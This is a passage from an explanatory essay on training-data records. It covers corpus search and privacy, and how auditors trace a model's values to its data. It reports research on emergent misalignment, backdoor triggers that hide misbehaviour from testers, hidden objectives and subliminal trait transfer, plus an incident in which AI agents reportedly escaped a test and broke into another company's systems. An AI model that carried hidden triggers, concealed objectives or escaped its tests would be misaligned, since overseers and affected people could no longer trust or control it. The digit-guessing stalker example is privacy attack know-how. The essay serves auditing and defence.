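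### Good records without consent

The best-documented model in Islam and Zaman's audit was Cerebras-GPT, which scored 18 out of 24. The chip company Cerebras trained it on the Pile, a public dataset whose curators published a paper and a datasheet describing all 22 of its sources. One source was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. The curators disclosed where the books came from, but hardly any of the authors had been asked for permission.

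Documentation did eventually help those authors. In 2023 *The Atlantic* published a search tool for Books3 that let thousands of writers check whether their books were in it. Some joined lawsuits against companies that had trained on the collection, which they could do because copyright law already gave them a claim. The passer-by at the festival might find equally clear proof that a developer had used the photograph, but in most US states would have no right to make the developer stop.

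The record for the newspaper page has the same limit. It shows that the developer trained Model A after the newspaper had refused, which is strong evidence for a complaint but does not prevent the training. Consent without records fails differently, because a developer may sincerely promise to honour refusals and then lose track of which of its datasets contain the pages.

A record's reliability also depends on who keeps it. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI companies, developers describe their data filtering in documentation for regulators. Kyrychenko and colleagues object that this relies on trust, because officials check the filtering only after someone has reported or detected an infringement. Outsiders can test some entries. For instance, the newspaper's server log should show a visit from the developer's crawler on the recorded date. If the log also shows visits that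 the developer did not record, the auditor has reason to doubt the rest of the record.

### Search without exposure

Strangers can use a searchable corpus to find the designer, as they can with image search tools. Publishing a corpus can make this much easier than it was on the web, because the corpus gathers pages that were scattered across many sites and keeps some that their authors have since deleted. A developer that keeps its data private protects people from this kind of search, but also prevents them from finding themselves in the data.

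One compromise is to return the number of matches without the text, but the counts can still reveal private details. Suppose a stalker knows the designer's area code and guesses that her name comes just before her phone number on the résumé. The stalker searches for the name and area code followed by 0, then by 1, and so on until the count is above zero, which reveals the next digit. Repeating this for seven missing digits takes at most 70 searches, compared with up to ten million for guessing the whole number at once.

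Low counts reveal the most to strangers, so the operator could refuse to show any count below 20. That would stop the stalker, but it would also withhold the counts that most private individuals need. The designer's résumé, for example, may appear in the corpus only twice, so the designer would learn nothing.

Marone and Van Durme proposed another method in *Data Portraits* (2023). The developer publishes a compact file made from short strings in the corpus, and people can check a passage they already have against it. The check shows only whether each string is probably present, so nobody can read the corpus from the file. The strings are 50 characters long, which makes them hard to guess from nothing, but someone who already knows most of a line could still try different endings. The method suits an author with a manuscript better than someone who wants to know what strangers have written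 about them.

For personal details, the operator could send the results only to the email address or phone number in the search. The designer would search for the email address on the résumé and receive the matching passages by email, while a stalker who searched for the same address would receive nothing. This works only if the person still controls the address or number, and it would not help the passer-by, whose picture has no name or address attached.

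The remaining option is to let a few vetted people search everything. The EU already requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers access to some of their data, and a similar rule could cover training sets. Courts have also arranged such access in lawsuits. Lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data on computers that the company controlled, and reported in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching. They also reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their results. OpenAI blamed the loss on a change the lawyers had requested. An auditor should therefore keep its own copy of its search results, or have a third party run the computers.

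A vetted auditor could search the training data for the festival photograph on the passer-by's behalf and report only whether it was there. The auditor could also check thousands of past objections at once, which no individual could do. But auditors will have time for only a small share of individual requests, so developers should still publish a searchable list of the websites they used.

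## Using training data records to audit a model's values

An auditor who can see a developer's training data can use it to check objections, and might also use records of it to trace where a model's values came from, if the data does shape them. A model's values are the preferences and priorities that its behaviour shows across many situations, such as how readily it would give up a stranger's privacy to settle an argument. Tests can measure those preferences but can't identify their source.

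### Experiments that changed the data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most text about AI, including stories about evil machines, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

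The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
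| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped even in scenarios that none of the added documents covered, so the model had not simply learned the answers to the test. The bad examples made no difference in those scenarios, which weakens the evidence that such text does harm.

Post-training did not erase these differences. All four models went through the same post-training, and the team then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training if the model has often encountered it.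 An auditor therefore can't predict a finished model's values by counting the bad documents in its pretraining data.

The team could afford only one training run per model, and a quiz answer doesn't show how a model would act. Still, a 25-point gap after identical post-training is hard to attribute to chance.

Post-training can change a model's values with far fewer documents. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, including some answers asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time after the same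 fine-tuning. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. An auditor who kept only the code could not tell this harmless dataset from the harmful one. Records of post-training data therefore need to include the request as well as the answer.

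### Political content in open datasets

Researchers can also compare a model with its data without changing either. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data is public, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They used language models to classify random samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Olmo 3's main pretraining data, 3.8% of the sampled documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by ratios ranging from 1.7 to 1 to 6.3 to 1, with the highest in post-training data.

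The team then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, and compared the answers with the positions that documents took on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Olmo 3 already leaned the same way before post-training.

These correlations are weaker evidence than the experiments. Each rests on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues say they do not show what would happen if someone changed the data. The datasets' positions also have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so Falcon's answers would probably match the data behind Olmo 3 almost as well as Falcon's own. The comparison therefore cannot show which documents produced a model's political leanings. To establish that, an auditor has to trace the behaviour to particular data and test the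 link.

### An audit in five steps

Suppose a chatbot advises users to publish a private person's address in 30% of test disputes, up from 10% in the previous version. An auditor could use training data records to investigate the increase.

1. **Form a hypothesis from the behaviour.** The auditor reads the bad answers and notices that they resemble forum threads in which users expose each other's details. Perhaps the model learned the habit from such threads.
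2. **Search the data.** A text search finds 40,000 of these threads, nearly all from a forum that the developer added after the previous version.
3. **Estimate influence.** The auditor calculates how much each thread contributed to the behaviour and does the same for a random sample of other documents. If the threads score no higher, the auditor looks elsewhere.
4. **Retrain without the suspect data.** The auditor also trains a comparison model without 40,000 forum threads picked at random, and repeats both runs several times.
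5. **Measure again.** Suppose the rate is 12% without the suspect threads and 29% without the random ones, and repeated runs differ by about two points. The threads then probably caused most of the increase. If both rates are 29%, the hypothesis was wrong.

Retraining is the most important step because searching only finds text that resembles the behaviour, and an influence score is only an estimate. It also takes the most computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip, even though they were far smaller than commercial models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) calls it computationally prohibitive to vary the pretraining data of large language models often enough for reliable statistics, so its experiments on pretraining data use small models and artificial data.

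An auditor has options that take less compute. If the suspect data came from post-training, the developer can repeat that stage alone from a saved copy of the model. If it came from pretraining, the auditor can add the suspect threads to a copy of a model that has never trained on them. Tice and colleagues found that good examples worked nearly as well when they came only at the end of pretraining. After post-training, the model that got the examples late chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model that got them throughout. Adding the threads late would show whether they can cause the behaviour, but not whether they caused it in the original model.

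### How to estimate influence

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a behaviour would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. The formula is

```
influence of example m on behaviour φ  =  − ∇φ(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(θ, m)
```

Here θ is the set of all the model's parameters, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as how likely the model is to recommend publishing the address. The gradient ∇φ has one entry per parameter, showing how fast φ rises as that parameter increases. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts example *m*, and ∇ℓ shows how fast ℓ rises as each parameter increases. The minus sign is there because training reduces the loss by moving the parameters in the direction opposite to ∇ℓ.

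The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. One example can't move the model far in a sharply curved direction, because even a small step would spoil the model's predictions on many other examples. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the steps in those directions and leaves larger ones in flat directions, where one example can move the model far.

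Take a model with two parameters, where ∇φ is (2, 1) and ∇ℓ for one forum thread is (−3, −1). Suppose the loss is ten times as steep for the first parameter, with curvatures of 10 and 1, and that the parameters do not interact. Extra weight on the thread then moves the parameters by 3/10 and 1/1, so the behaviour measure changes by

```
2 × 0.3  +  1 × 1  =  1.6
```

The result is positive, so training on the thread makes the behaviour more likely, and most of the effect comes from the second parameter. Without the Hessian, the result would be 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the first parameter would seem to matter most. Leaving out the Hessian can therefore change which documents rank highest.

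A model with 7 billion parameters would have a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, too many to store, so researchers approximate the Hessian or drop it. The formula also assumes that the change in the training documents' weight is small and that training has minimized the model's loss. Neither assumption holds exactly when an auditor removes thousands of documents from a real model's training data.

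### Where influence scores work

When the behaviour measure is based on a single answer, influence scores tend to pick out documents worded like that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food.

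Kowal and colleagues instead measure influence on a concept inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can find a direction in them that tends to accompany a trait such as "evil". Their method, Concept Influence, replaces φ with the strength of the activations in that direction. For the revenge answer, the method identified text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

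The team tested the method on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained bad medical advice, insecure code, abnormal opinions or mistakes in school mathematics. They fine-tuned models on each dataset, ranked the examples by influence, removed the top or bottom of the ranking and retrained. Removing the highest-ranked examples consistently made the models less "evil", as scored by another language model, and Concept Influence did this better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a much worse model than training on all of them.

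Kowal and colleagues also tested a shortcut that skips the gradients and checks how strongly each example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to invert the Hessian. At those speeds, scoring Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents would take one machine about 18 years with the shortcut and 357 years with influence functions. A thousand machines could finish in about six days with the shortcut or four months with influence functions. It therefore makes sense to search for likely documents first and score only those.

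The shortcut sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, where the link between the data and the trait is least obvious. It worked best on OASST1, a more realistic dataset of conversations that people wrote to train assistants. Training a model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the shortcut rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The harm was small even with all the conversations, but the result suggests that a developer can sometimes leave out most of a dataset without losing its benefit.

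### What influence scores leave unexplained

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some harmful examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which led it to give misaligned answers to about 45% of their test questions. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen by different methods, and retrained the model 12 times for each method.

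| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| 20% at random | about 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

The scores clearly contain information, since removing examples at random had no effect. A strong classifier of harmful text separated the examples less well than the scores did, although it can tell good advice from bad almost perfectly. But a developer who deleted the worst fifth of the examples would still have a badly misaligned model. In another test, training on a low-scoring 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate of 20%, compared with up to 60% for a high-scoring 5%, so a low score does not mean an example is harmless.

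Paulo and colleagues also tried to find out why some examples influenced the model more than others. They had a language model rate how wrong, potentially harmful, subtle and overconfident the advice was, and how vulnerable the user was. Influential examples were more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but the link was moderate. Choosing examples by these ratings also changed the model less than choosing them by influence. The researchers acknowledge that they have no convincing explanation. An auditor with influence scores could tell a developer which documents to examine or remove, but not what is wrong with them.

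The scores also depend on the model. Two versions of the same model that started from different random settings produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 on bad advice about cars, and some were negative on career and education advice. Therefore, an auditor who cannot get a company's parameters cannot rely on an open model instead.

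Removing whole documents from training data is sometimes too coarse. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic language to its training data. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's command of language. The influence scores did not separate toxic passages from common words and odd fragments in harmless documents. When the researchers suppressed only the toxic passages during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

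### When methods disagree

An auditor's findings may also depend on the method used to score training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 such methods, using seven models and five kinds of task. Some methods use gradients, as influence functions do. Others compare the model's activations, measure similarity of meaning with a separate program, or count shared words.

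Methods of different kinds mostly ranked the training examples very differently. They agreed more on the simpler question of which of two examples matters more. The researchers tried to predict one method's answers to this question from another's scores, where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, accuracy passed 65% only when one method counted shared words and the other compared meanings.

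The methods measure different things, so their disagreement does not show that all of them are wrong. Schoenegger and Roth found that word-counting methods often picked out repeated instructions in the prompts, while gradient methods grouped examples that called for similar behaviour. A tool that matches wording, such as OLMoTrace, may therefore point to quite different documents than an influence function would.

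Schoenegger and Roth also warn that, because the methods disagree, someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make. A company accused of drawing its model's politics from one newspaper could try several methods and publish the result that clears it. The auditor should choose the method before seeing any scores, report every method tried, and settle disagreements by retraining the model.

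### Reinforcement learning

Attribution is even harder in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. Most of the data at this stage is the model's own output rather than material collected from the web.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested methods for attributing a model's behaviour to its training by planting a behaviour with a known cause. A small model got a bonus reward for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT", so the methods should have pointed to the attempts that earned the bonus. They did about four to five times better than chance, but so did ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, which ignores the behaviour entirely. This showed that the methods had found the steps in which the model was learning a lot rather than the attempts that taught it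 the word.

Scoring attempts one by one did not solve the problem, because the results changed between three otherwise identical training runs, and even when Nautiyal generated new answers from the same model. Only retraining reliably identified the cause. In an earlier, similar experiment, retraining without the rewarded attempts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random attempts had no effect.

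The training logs held only hashes of the model's attempts, so Nautiyal had to generate new attempts to score. Developers who want auditors to be able to trace what a model learned from rewards should store the text of each attempt and its reward.

### What records add to behavioural tests

Behavioural tests don't need records, and an auditor should usually start with them. But they can miss behaviour that appears only under special conditions. Betley and colleagues, for example, made models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A tester who never typed the trigger would think the model was safe. Someone with the fine-tuning data could notice that the same odd word appeared in all the harmful examples.

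Records also help a developer choose a remedy, because the same behaviour could have different causes. Suppose a chatbot advises users to expose people. If it learned this from one forum, the developer can remove that forum from the training data. If it learned this from raters who preferred blunt answers, removing the forum would achieve nothing.

There is little direct evidence of how much training data helps auditors. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) mention an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the exercise does not show how much the data contributed. The paper's own experiments do not show this either, because they use "data" to mean the number of questions an auditor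 may ask the model.

A fairer test would compare four groups of auditors. All four could question the model, but the second would also have its training data, the third its parameters, and the fourth both. Each group would have the same amount of time to examine several models with different hidden objectives. If the data helped only auditors who also had the parameters, there would be less reason to press companies for data alone.

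Outside auditors currently get far less access than they would need to trace a model's behaviour to its training data and retrain the model. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

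### Traits that pass through harmless data

An auditor searching the training data will miss a harmful document that looks neither harmful nor relevant. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that data can change a model's preferences without appearing related to them. They instructed a teacher language model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed anything but plain numbers and fine-tuned a student model on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

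Misalignment can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned by training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. They also had the teacher solve school mathematics problems and kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers.

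The trait passed reliably only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. If two models start with identical parameters and the first takes a small step in training, then training the second to imitate the first, even on unrelated text, pushes the second's parameters in a similar direction. The numbers reflect small shifts in the teacher's parameters, and a student with the same starting parameters shifts in a similar way, even though the numbers have no meaning connected with owls.

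Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and not when they adjusted all of a model's parameters. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it depended on details such as whether the test used the same opening instructions as the training. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, but only two of the five traits it tested passed strongly. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. Cloud and colleagues' theorem does not resolve the dispute,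 because it gives only the direction of the change, not its size.

Even an occasional effect matters for audits, because *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns in such data as invisible to human inspection. A keyword search would not connect a list of numbers with owls. The best protection is to record which model generated each piece of synthetic data, what instructions it was given, and which base model it started from. If those records showed that a misaligned model with the same base model as the chatbot had written the chatbot's mathematics exercises, an auditor would know to investigate them even if they looked harmless. Cloud and colleagues likewise conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from as well as how models behave.

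The record should also cover models that only select data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method in which a teacher model's preferences only affect which existing examples go into the training set. Because the developers of Apertus disclosed that they used Qwen3-32B as a judge, an auditor would know to compare the two models' values.

Auditors may eventually be able to do some of this auditing without the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports using the changes that fine-tuning made to a student model's parameters to identify traits the student had acquired. This requires the parameters from before and after fine-tuning, which companies guard at least as closely as their data.

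### What each kind of record lets an auditor find

Developers can disclose their training data in several degrees of detail, and each supports different parts of an audit.

| What the auditor has | What they can find | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Broad types of source, and whether the developer used AI-generated text | Particular sites and documents |
| Source list with the amount from each site and model | Newly added sites, a lean towards certain outlets, and text from a suspect model | What the documents say |
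| Full data | Documents on a subject, the positions they take, and possible trigger words | Whether the model learned from them |
| Full data, parameters and saved copies of the model | Estimates of influence, and effects confirmed by retraining | Often, why the influential examples matter |

A public summary of training data is not detailed enough for most audits of a model's values. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists types of site but not the sites themselves, so an auditor could not use it to check whether OpenAI had added the forum with the exposed addresses.

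A source list can indicate the political leaning of a training dataset. Ceron and colleagues analyzed the politics of documents in three pretraining datasets, then checked their findings by counting articles from news outlets with known leanings. The two results leaned the same way. An outsider could repeat the count for a commercial model if the company published the number of documents from each news site, even if it released none of the articles.

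Auditors benefit most from having both the training data and a list of its sources, because the full data is not always more useful than the list. If the files do not record which model wrote the synthetic text, an auditor could read all of it and still miss a trait that the model passed on through numbers.

Companies have good reasons not to publish their parameters and saved models, but they could let an auditor run the calculations on company machines. The auditor should choose the documents to score and the random comparison group, because a company that chose them could steer the result. Retraining is expensive, so the company and the auditor could agree in advance on a budget for it and on what would trigger it, such as a large difference in values between two versions of a model.

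### Whether consent records help

Most of this auditing does not depend on whether people consented to the use of their data. A forum thread produces the same gradient whether its author gave permission, refused or never heard of the developer. A consent field in the training data records would not have helped Paulo and colleagues understand why some bad advice did more damage.

Consent records help auditors study what is missing from a dataset. A search covers only the documents that are there, so an auditor could search a developer's news articles thoroughly without realising that most large newspapers had refused to be included. A log of refusals shows which sites the developer left out and when, and the auditor can then test whether their absence changed the model's values. To avoid using the refused pages against their owners' wishes, the auditor can remove similar pages that nobody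 has refused, such as those from other newspapers with the same range of subjects, then retrain the model and measure what changes.

Records of which users agreed to training can reveal a skew in post-training data. If a company asks before training on chats and one user in ten agrees, those users may be younger, or may care less about privacy, than the rest. A model trained on their chats could pick up their priorities. The company can give an auditor the share of users in each country and age group who agreed, without naming anyone.

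Honouring refusals also limits what auditors can do, because once a developer deletes data, nobody can exactly repeat the training run that used it. That could matter if the developer had deleted a large share of the chats used in post-training. Developers should accept this limit, since keeping everything in case of an audit would defeat the purpose of deletion. They can still keep the results of earlier audits and the number of items deleted from each source.

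Influence scores don't determine whether a developer needed permission. Matlin and colleagues state that a document's contribution to a model never confers permission to train on it. A low score is no defence either. A developer could truthfully tell the graphic designer that the résumé had almost no influence on the model's values, but the model might still give out the phone number.
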